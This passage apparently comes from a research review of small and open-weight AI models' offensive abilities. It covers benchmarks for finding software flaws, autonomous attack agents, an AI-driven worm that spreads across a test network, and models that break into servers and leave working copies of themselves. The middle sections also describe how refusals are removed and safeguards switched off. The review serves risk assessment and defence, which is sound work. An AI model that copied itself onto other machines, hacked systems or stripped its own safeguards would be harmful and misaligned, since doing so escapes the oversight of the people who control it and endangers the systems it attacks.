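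One person spending ten minutes on each flag would need about 28 working weeks to check them all. The model has marked only a third of the program as free of flaws. The next table shows how low the false-alarm rate must be for the list of flags to be useful, still assuming that the model catches every flaw.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Total flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
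| 66.7% | 6,660 | 6,670 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 999 | 1,009 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 50% |

The two-thirds rate comes from a single function, and repaired code may be harder to judge than ordinary code. A repair usually changes a few lines and leaves the risky operations around them in place. Repairs also often add a check, and models may have learned to associate such checks with dangerous code.

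Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-JEV*, found a bias of this kind in Qwen3.5-4B. They had the model score the risk of 271 functions before and after repair. It gave the repaired version the higher score in about 60% of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. Training on ordinary labelled examples raised this share to 67%. Training that included flawed functions alongside their repaired versions lowered it to 52%, so even the improved model was no better than guessing at this comparison.

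Zhao and colleagues also tested their improved system, which averages the scores of five trained copies of the model, on 7,270 functions. Of these, 322 were flawed and most of the others were ordinary code. With a low threshold, the system flagged 306 of the flawed functions but also 54% of the sound ones. With a strict threshold, it flagged only 1% of the sound functions but just 33 of the flawed ones.

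In the invented program, the low threshold would produce about 5,400 flags, of which 0.18% would be real. The strict threshold would produce about 100 flags and find one of the 10 flaws. So even on ordinary code, nearly all of this system's flags would be false alarms at either threshold. It scores each function without writing out any reasoning, and a reasoning model might do better.

### Searching whole files and programs

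*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tests whether models can find the same two flaws without AISLE's help. It covers five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts to find the flaw when given a whole file and eight when given only the flawed function.

When given whole files, no model found either flaw reliably. For the OpenBSD flaw, Qwen 3.6-plus named the right function as its main finding once, and none of the others did. For the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 did so twice. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of its eight attempts, but only after reporting a different problem.

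Flaws were much easier to find in single functions. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt. Opus 4.6 also identified at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw every time, though it explained all three only once. Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times.

The contrast shows how much of AISLE's result depended on choosing the function in advance. It is weak evidence about small models, because neither of the open models was small. Eight attempts are also too few to be conclusive, because a model that succeeds 31% of the time would fail all eight about once in twenty. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs. Semgrep also did not fully reproduce Anthropic's method, since it used a simple prompt, while Mythos Preview could test its guesses by running the program.

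A week after his first tests, Fort answered the objection about whole files in *System Over Model*, which describes a simple scanner that gives a cheap model every file in turn. The model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. It then looks for flaws in response to a second prompt, which includes worked examples of common memory mistakes. The model reviews each finding several times, using the results of text searches through the rest of the program, and the last review determines whether the finding is kept.

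This scanner gave gpt-oss-20b the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file. The model found the flaw in two of three runs and did not report it in any of three runs on the repaired file. This large improvement on its earlier record came from the harness rather than the model. But Fort counted only reports of this one flaw, so the model could have raised many other false alarms about the repaired file. The worked examples also suited this type of mistake, and Fort reports no similar success with the OpenBSD flaw.

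Fort then used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, to scan the roughly 35,000 files of the kernel, the core of the FreeBSD operating system. Hundreds of findings remained after the reviews. With help from coding assistants, he examined the 30 to 40 with the scanner's highest confidence ratings. He reported several bugs to FreeBSD, whose developers have confirmed some of them. The scans and related tests cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting human work.

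In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar describes a run of Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, with two models that fit on one consumer graphics card. clearbluejar teaches courses on using AI to find flaws. At first, the scanner didn't report the known flaw with either model. Gemma 4 31B cited a safety check that wasn't in the code. gpt-oss-20b found the flaw, but its reviews of the finding were inconsistent, so the scanner dropped it.

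Gemma and gpt-oss-20b would both have looked incapable if each had been run only once. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of that file, five of them with a 4-bit version on a local machine. gpt-oss-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 further tries.

False alarms persisted across repeated runs. Gemma's first run had reported 30 flaws, and clearbluejar checked each against the code and found one real defect. At the same rate of reporting, the whole kernel would yield about 21,000 reports. The true number would probably be much lower, because these files handle network data and are therefore more likely to be flagged.

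### Results on a larger set of flaws

Most of this dispute is about two flaws, far too few to rank models. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, built at AISLE from 95 real flaws in eight projects. Each model received the files containing the flaw, but no description of it, and had four runs. A separate model judged whether any finding matched the real flaw in location, cause and effect.

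| Model | Total parameters | Flaws found, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 40 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | Undisclosed | 65 |

The 35-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as one more than three times as large. The programming language mattered more than model size. The middle-ranked model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, a language for web applications, but only 31% of those in C, the usual language of operating systems. Simecek and colleagues suggest that C flaws often depend on events spread across many parts of a program, so the evidence may lie outside the files the model sees. Repeated runs also helped, since a single run found on average only 68% of the flaws that four runs found together.

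The test probably overstates how well all the models find flaws. AISLE's own AI system had found every one of the 95 flaws, so the set excludes any that such systems can't find. Every task also contained a flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would report a flaw in a file that has none.

### Verifying suspected flaws

A better harness could help small models most with verification. clearbluejar added a stage to Fort's scanner in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspected flaw, by tracing the code back to the point where outside data enters. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's 21 to 4, though the remaining findings still needed checking by hand. The known flaw was not among Gemma's 30, so clearbluejar tested it separately, and it passed the new stage all five times.

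Small models can also dismiss real flaws at this stage. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 pairs of functions, each pair consisting of a flawed version and a repaired one. One agent picked out suspicious lines of code. A second agent, running the same model, traced how data reached each line and tried to confirm or dismiss the suspicion.

| Result | Qwen 3.8 27B | Claude Opus 5.5 |
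|---|---|---|
| Picked out the flaw | 56% | 77% |
| Confirmed it for the right reason | 26% | 73% |
| Flagged the repaired version | 23% | 54% |

Qwen lost more than half of the flaws it had already picked out, while Opus kept nearly all of them. Opus also flagged more than half of the repaired functions as flawed, so false alarms are a problem for frontier models too.

Pinzger and colleagues estimate that if 3% of a project's functions were flawed, a developer using Opus would inspect about 20 flagged functions for each flawed one. The same calculation gives about 19 for Qwen, so its list would have no higher a proportion of false alarms, but it would contain less than half as many of the flawed functions. Both figures assume that ordinary functions trigger false alarms as often as repaired ones.

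The comparison may understate what Qwen can do because the team limited it to 4,096 tokens of reasoning at a time, far less than small reasoning models often use on hard problems. But turning its reasoning off barely changed how many flaws it confirmed, so a higher limit might not have helped much.

Small models can also be trained specifically to find flaws. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked analyses by DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, after removing analyses that reached wrong answers. The training set included repaired functions so that the model would learn to tell them from flawed ones. With a harness that collected related code from elsewhere in the program, the model found 15 previously unknown flaws in five widely used projects. This is strong evidence that a small model can take part in a real search, but the count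 doesn't show how many false alarms the model also raised.

### Exploiting a flaw

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses finding flaws and exploiting them separately, with different conclusions for each. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

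The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

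Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. This is partly because it can build a working attack, which proves that a suspected flaw is real. A model that can't do this has to rely on weaker checks.

Some reported flaws can be checked with free tools that detect memory errors as a program runs. Carlini and colleagues say these tools perfectly separate real memory errors from false ones. In the tests by Fort, clearbluejar and Pinzger's team, the small models worked only from the text of the code and could not run the program. A harness that let them run it might remove many of their false alarms about memory errors.

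None of these tests shows that a small model can exploit a flaw by itself. Fort asked models to discuss how an attack might work but not to build one, and he says that building one may depend more on frontier models. Tests in which models attack simulated networks give more direct evidence.

### Cheap scanning for defenders

Fort argues more broadly that small models favour defence. Defenders can afford to run a cheap model on every file instead of choosing where to use an expensive one, and this broad coverage may make up for weaker reasoning. A project can also scan each change before releasing it. With an open-weight model, a company can do this on its own machines without showing its code to anyone.

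Attackers can run the same scan. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writes that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer think it possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but say attackers could gain at first if leading companies release models carelessly. Careful release can't do much to prevent misuse of models that people have already downloaded.

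False alarms also create more work for defenders than for attackers. In the invented program with 6,670 flags, a defender who wants to repair all 10 flaws has to check nearly the whole list. An attacker needs only one flaw and, checking in random order, would find the first after about 600 flags on average. Someone also has to write and install each repair. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

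Defenders have advantages too. They can repair a flaw without first working out how to exploit it, and they can find it before the program is public. Cheap scanning therefore probably helps projects that have people to review the findings and make repairs. It could hurt small volunteer projects if outsiders send them unchecked reports. Fort himself says that a flood of such reports led curl to stop paying people for finding flaws.

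## Attack agents tested on isolated networks

A small model can take over a badly protected machine without human help. With enough supporting software, a model running on a single data-centre card can spread through a network of such machines. Both results depended heavily on what the researchers built around the model and on how weak they made the targets. Large open-weight models trail the frontier by several months at hacking and cost much less to run, but only frontier models are known to have beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. None of these tests included active defenders.

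Attacking a network is harder than recognising a flaw in isolated code because each step depends on earlier ones, so one uncorrected mistake can end the attack. These experiments therefore test an agent's ability to persist and recover from mistakes as much as its knowledge of security.

### An 8-billion-parameter model against one machine

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, University of Virginia, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model against Metasploitable2, a machine deliberately built with security flaws for students to practise on. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would fit on a laptop.

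An ordinary program, the controller, scanned the machine, listed the services open to the network and ranked them by how promising they looked. The model then proposed a command, which the controller checked and ran. If the command failed, the model received the result and could propose another, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model ran locally, without human direction.

You and colleagues treated each service as a separate task and counted it as complete only if the agent proved that it could run commands on the machine through that service. Useful partial progress did not count. Over three runs, the agent completed 6 of 55 tasks (10.9%). It succeeded with the same two services every time and failed with all the others.

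For both of those services, the scan results pointed to one obvious action. Elsewhere the model invented commands and misread their output. When the controller reported a failure, the model often proposed much the same command in different words.

The model may have contributed little even to the six successes. The controller ranked one of the two services at the top of the list, and You and colleagues acknowledge that a simple script working down the list might have got into both, though they did not test this. Walkthroughs for Metasploitable2 are also common online, so the model may have memorized the answers. You and colleagues describe the model as off-the-shelf in one place and tuned for cybersecurity in another, so it's unclear how well the result represents ordinary models of this size.

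You et al. still see a threat, because an attacker could repeat a nearly free process across thousands of machines. But repetition helps most when failures are partly due to chance. This agent failed on the same services in all three runs, so more attempts on the same machine would probably add little. Across many machines, it would mostly get into those with an equally obvious weakness, which a conventional script can also find.

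### A worm that runs its own model

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, used an attack its makers had built in, so repairing the flaw it exploited stopped it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it meets. The team, led from the University of Toronto, ran the worm in a sealed virtual network and withheld many of the details needed to rebuild it.

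The team used an open-weight model from 2025, compressed to fit on one Nvidia A100 card with 80 GB of memory, and did not retrain it. That is more than three times the memory of a 24 GB gaming card, and enough for a model of over 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about models that fit on a home computer than "single GPU" might suggest.

The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. The team planted at least one flaw in each. These included known bugs in old software, default passwords and careless settings. The worm started on one infected machine with no information about the rest of the network and ran for 7 days without human help. The team repeated this 15 times.

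| Average result per run | Machines, of 33 | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Installed a running copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the share of machines exploited among those whose flaws the worm had identified (23.1 of 31.3).

Only 44% of attempts to exploit a flaw worked, but copies of the worm kept returning to machines that earlier copies had failed to take. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, five attempts per machine would take about 94% of the machines. The worm held only 70% after a week, so some machines were probably much harder to take than others. Even so, retrying worked far better here than in Virginia, perhaps because each copy could approach a machine differently.

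The worm needed about five days to reach half the network because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. A conventional worm that repeats one fixed attack can spread much faster, so defenders would have more time to respond to an AI worm like this one. Faster models and hardware will reduce that advantage.

The worm might spread even more slowly in practice, because the team saved hardware by running the model on a shared pool of graphics cards instead of making the worm set up its own model on each captured machine. In a separate test, the worm installed a working model along with a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. A worm that can do this uses its victims' computing power, so spreading costs the attacker almost nothing, and no AI company can stop it by closing an account.

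### Whether a harness can supply missing knowledge

Earlier evaluations had found models of this size too weak for sustained attacks. Guan and colleagues argue that the models could already make good enough decisions but lacked information. For example, a small model may identify a server's type of weakness and then fail because it lacks the exact command syntax.

Their harness is designed to fill such gaps. It divides an attack into phases and shows the model only what matters in the current phase. It also records what the worm has discovered and looks up relevant guidance and public descriptions of flaws. Specialised tools handle routine work the model would otherwise get wrong.

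The best evidence for this claim comes from three extra machines. Their flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. The model gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%) when the harness supplied public information. For two of the flaws, a single document of published instructions was enough.

This result supports the idea that a fairly small model can hold the procedures for reasoning and look up the facts it needs. It also weakens one reason to expect small models to be safe, their limited knowledge, because an attacker can store the missing facts in a searchable collection alongside the model.

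The model exploited general weaknesses, such as bad settings, about as often as documented flaws (55% and 52%, averaged across machines). Nobody had published ready-made attacks for the general weaknesses, so the model had to construct its own from general guidance.

Besides supplying facts, the harness stopped the model from moving to a new phase too early and forced it to abandon plans that kept failing. The model had repeatedly made errors when it tried to install copies of the worm by itself, so the team wrote tools for that step. Installations on captured machines then succeeded 88% of the time, in large part because of the programmers' work.

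Missing knowledge also doesn't explain most of the remaining failures. In about two thirds of the failed attempts to exploit a flaw, the model chose a suitable approach but then wrote faulty code or misused a tool. Better documentation might prevent some of these errors, but a model that writes more reliable code would probably help more. The claim that a harness can replace missing knowledge seems right for well-documented flaws, but it is less clear how much a harness can replace skill.

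### An unusually easy network to infect

Guan and colleagues designed the network to test whether the worm could adapt to different flaws, so they removed most of the obstacles a real attacker would meet. Every machine had a flaw and could reach every other machine. None had antivirus software, an active firewall or an intrusion detection system.

If only 3 of the 33 machines had been vulnerable, the worm would have taken about two of them at the same 70% success rate, and it would have spent much of its time on the 30 it couldn't enter. It also did nothing to hide, and left regular traces that monitoring software could recognise. Guan and colleagues chose not to test concealment, but they warn that a real attacker could use the same model to help hide a worm. The experiment shows that this kind of worm can work, but it gives no good estimate of how far one would spread through an ordinary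 company.

### Breaking in and leaving a copy

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight and frontier models on a shorter task. The agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request.

The open-weight models copied themselves. Closed models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters. The first two result columns below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

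| Model | Took control of the server | Left a working copy | Left a working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, also left a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Air and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.6-27B already matches it. At 4 bits, Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card, although the team ran it on an 80 GB card. The match is approximate because there were few runs. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, so the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%.

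The final success rate understates how well the older frontier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, can break into a server. Both took control of the server in every run, while Qwen3.6-27B failed to do so in 42% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B had a higher final success rate only because of what happened after the break-in. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the 119 GB of model files it had to copy, while Qwen3.6-27B had fewer files to move.

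The larger Qwen model, with 122 billion parameters, may have scored below the smaller Qwen3.6-27B for a similar reason. It ran in a different harness, where a first agent had to take control and then start a second agent to do the copying. In half the runs where the larger model took control, the second agent never started. Qwen3.6-27B also had to hand over to a second agent, and did so in 27 of 28 cases.

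A working copy of a model can then attack another machine. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, entering each through a different flaw. It needed one prompt at the start and no human help after that.

This was a single completed chain, and chains of this length probably fail much more often than they succeed. When Air and colleagues tested the three links separately with the 122-billion-parameter model, it succeeded in 19%, 9% and 6% of runs without a refusal. Multiplying these rates gives the whole chain about a one in a thousand chance of success.

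The servers were also easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, had no defences, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt told the agent which server to attack, and each server had a graphics card large enough for the model. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with suitable hardware would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

### How far large open-weight models trail

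The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability more systematically, though with models far too large for a home computer. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

On 70 tasks, each testing a specific security skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

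The lag was longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a built-in 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking.

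AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a security skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Still, both lags are mostly shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI did little to adapt its tests to the open-weight models, so their best performance may be slightly higher than the results show.

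These models were also much cheaper at their developers' list prices. The last column compares each open-weight model with a Claude model on tasks that both solved every time.

| Models compared | Cost of 100 million tokens on a range | Cost per task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

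V4-Pro cost about a 45th as much as Opus 4.5 on the shared tasks, which it could already solve reliably. The low price of a range run doesn't help an attacker if the model gets stuck, but where the model can do the job, the saving would allow many more attempts on the same budget.

A larger open-weight model soon got further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

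How far Kimi K3 lags depends on whether models are compared by when they first completed The Last Ones or by the average number of steps they completed. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so Kimi K3 was about three months behind by the first measure. But Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while Kimi K3's average was closer to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months before Kimi K3.

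Kimi K3 was weaker at the harder work of building attacks on a web browser's code. It did not manage to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

Few criminals could run Kimi K3 on their own hardware. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) puts its size at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. But criminals could run it on rented servers, because its developer later released the weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

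Models that fit on one consumer graphics card are probably further behind. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight model of any size trailed by about four months, while a model near the size limit for one card trailed by at least ten. If the same six-month difference applied to hacking, these smaller models would trail by roughly 10 to 13 months. This is a rough guess, because hacking over many steps may depend more on model size than index scores do.

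### The hardest range

Frontier models have since succeeded on a harder range than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no planted route. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A model that can do this relies less on people to prepare its tools, as the Toronto team had to do for its worm.

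Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Frontier models still fail at some harder tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, but none in the top category.

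If open-weight models keep trailing frontier models by 4 to 7 months, the largest open-weight models could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that frontier models have made since April 2026. Kimi K3 narrowed but did not close the gap to those frontier models.

### Why the results differ

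The Virginia agent's 10.9% success rate and the worm's 70% differ partly because the two teams counted different things. You and colleagues counted services, while Guan and colleagues counted machines. The Virginia agent took control of its one machine in all three runs, so it would score 100% by the Toronto team's measure. That score would overstate the agent's ability because the machine was easy to attack, but the comparison shows how much a success rate depends on the scoring and the target.

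The tests also differed in length. The Virginia runs lasted about four minutes on average, while the worm had seven days, roughly 2,400 times as long. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A short test may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker could do by running a model for a week.

Differences between the harnesses probably matter too. Virginia's controller ranked the services and blocked some badly formed commands, but the model had to rely on its training for how to attack each service, whereas the Toronto harness looked up that information. The worm's model may also have been more than ten times larger, so we can't tell from these two experiments how much of the difference in results came from the harness. To find out, researchers would need to run the same model in both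 harnesses against the same machines.

Other tests suggest that the harness can matter a great deal. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consultancy had the models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Guan and colleagues cite Incalmo, a system built on large closed models, which succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks after its developers redesigned the harness. They also cite an experiment in which better prompts and further training, using eight hours of computation on a data-centre card, improved a 32-billion-parameter model's performance by over 40%.

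The choice of model still matters in a good harness. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, presumably in much the same harness. A harness seems to help most when the flaws are already documented and the model mainly needs guidance to exploit them. Many real organisations leave such flaws unfixed, so a small model in a good harness could threaten them well before it could break into a hardened network.

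## Tests of chemical and biological help, and of refusals

Open-weight models now score higher than experts on written tests of laboratory biology, probably including at least one that fits on a consumer graphics card. But in the largest public trial in a real laboratory, frontier models gave beginners little measurable help with the work, and none of the main trials isolates the effect of a small model. Refusals are weak protection, because reasoning training often erodes them and anyone with the weights can remove them. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but a filtered model can still use documents that someone gives it.

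### Why the results are hard to check

A model's help with laboratory work is harder to test than its ability to attack a network. In a network attack, the agent and the researchers testing it get the result of a command within seconds. A laboratory procedure can take weeks, and it may fail because the instructions were wrong or because someone contaminated a sample. Much of the skill is also tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and rarely write it down. Researchers can't have someone make a weapon to test a model's advice, so they mostly test harmless work that needs similar skills.

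*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three kinds of test. Automated tests give the model questions or computer tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its answers. Human uplift trials measure how people perform with a model's help. Automated tests are cheap and repeatable, but they don't capture the back-and-forth of real use.

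Even written answers are hard to grade, because an answer can look expert and still contain an error that ruins the result. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, planted mistakes in chemical procedures to see whether automatic graders would detect them. A grader that counted expected technical terms caught 10.5% of the mistakes, and one that compared each stage with reference answers caught 50.9%. When choosing the better of two answers, the term-counting grader agreed with human experts 75% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts' choice 72% of the time.

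Training that rewards checkable answers has the same difficulty. If the compression hypothesis is also right about factual knowledge, small models should be less dangerous in biology and chemistry than in hacking.

Some biological work is done on a computer, where a program can check it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open-weight models on many tests. In one test, the models produce DNA designs that a program can grade, and 11 of the 13 solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts.

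### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

Reflection AI also gave the 13 models four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. In three of the tests, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A question with four statements has 15 possible answers and one with ten has 1,023, so a random guess succeeds at most about 7% of the time.

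On the molecular biology test, the models scored between 43% and 59%, compared with 33% for experts answering questions in their own fields. On the human pathogens test, they scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts.

The 13 models include Muse Glimmer, which Paradigma lists at 30 billion parameters in its comparison of mathematics scores. If this is the same model, then a model that fits on a consumer graphics card beats the expert score on both tests, which weakens the idea that small models can't hold specialised biology knowledge. The tests cover practical troubleshooting, but only in writing, and all-or-nothing grading may especially penalise people who know most of an answer.

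### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Those scores are for models as their developers released them, and an attacker could train a model further. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI used gpt-oss-120b, which is too large for a consumer graphics card, and did not test gpt-oss-20b. The study assumes a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

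The team removed the model's refusals, trained it to use a web browser and added expert biology data. Its scores rose on many biology tests. Part of the gain came simply from removing the refusals, since the released model had scored zero on one test by declining to answer. On OpenAI's four internal tests, the trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI o3 on one test and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on data aimed at that skill. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

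In hacking, the trained model also did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be well below its threshold for high risk.

Using extra test-time compute to generate many answers and take the most common one had helped DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics, but it brought no improvement on the two biology tests where the team tried it. That makes sense if the errors come from missing knowledge, because repeated attempts can cancel out only random slips.

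The trained gpt-oss scored about the same as other open-weight models of the time, or slightly higher. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser by about 3 to 5 points. Without a browser, at least one other open-weight model usually scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the other models the same extra training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already do with them. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and went ahead.

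By November 2026, newer open-weight models had overtaken gpt-oss-120b on all four SecureBio tests in Reflection AI's comparison. Kimi K3 scored highest on two, GLM-5.2 on virology, and Reflection's own model, Beam, on human pathogens. The models were tested without extra training in biology, so the newer models' worst-case scores could be higher.

OpenAI and Reflection both judged their releases partly by what other open-weight models could already do. This is reasonable for a single release, but over many releases, small increases in capability can add up to a large one without any of them looking important.

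### Beginners in the laboratory

Misuse depends on what a person can do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off.

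Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The true success rate with models could be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet-only group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Models did seem to help with the earlier stages. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any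 single model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements.

Models help beginners much more when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 beginners for biology questions and programming tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to several models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

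On the human pathogens test, beginners scored 10% without models and 41% with them, above the experts' 31%. Yet the models often did better alone than beginners did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while beginners using them scored only 25%. The beginners evidently failed to use some of the correct answers available to them, so models could help people more as people get better at using them.

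Reflection AI ran a smaller trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and they had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. An expert scored each plan against a list of necessary elements.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

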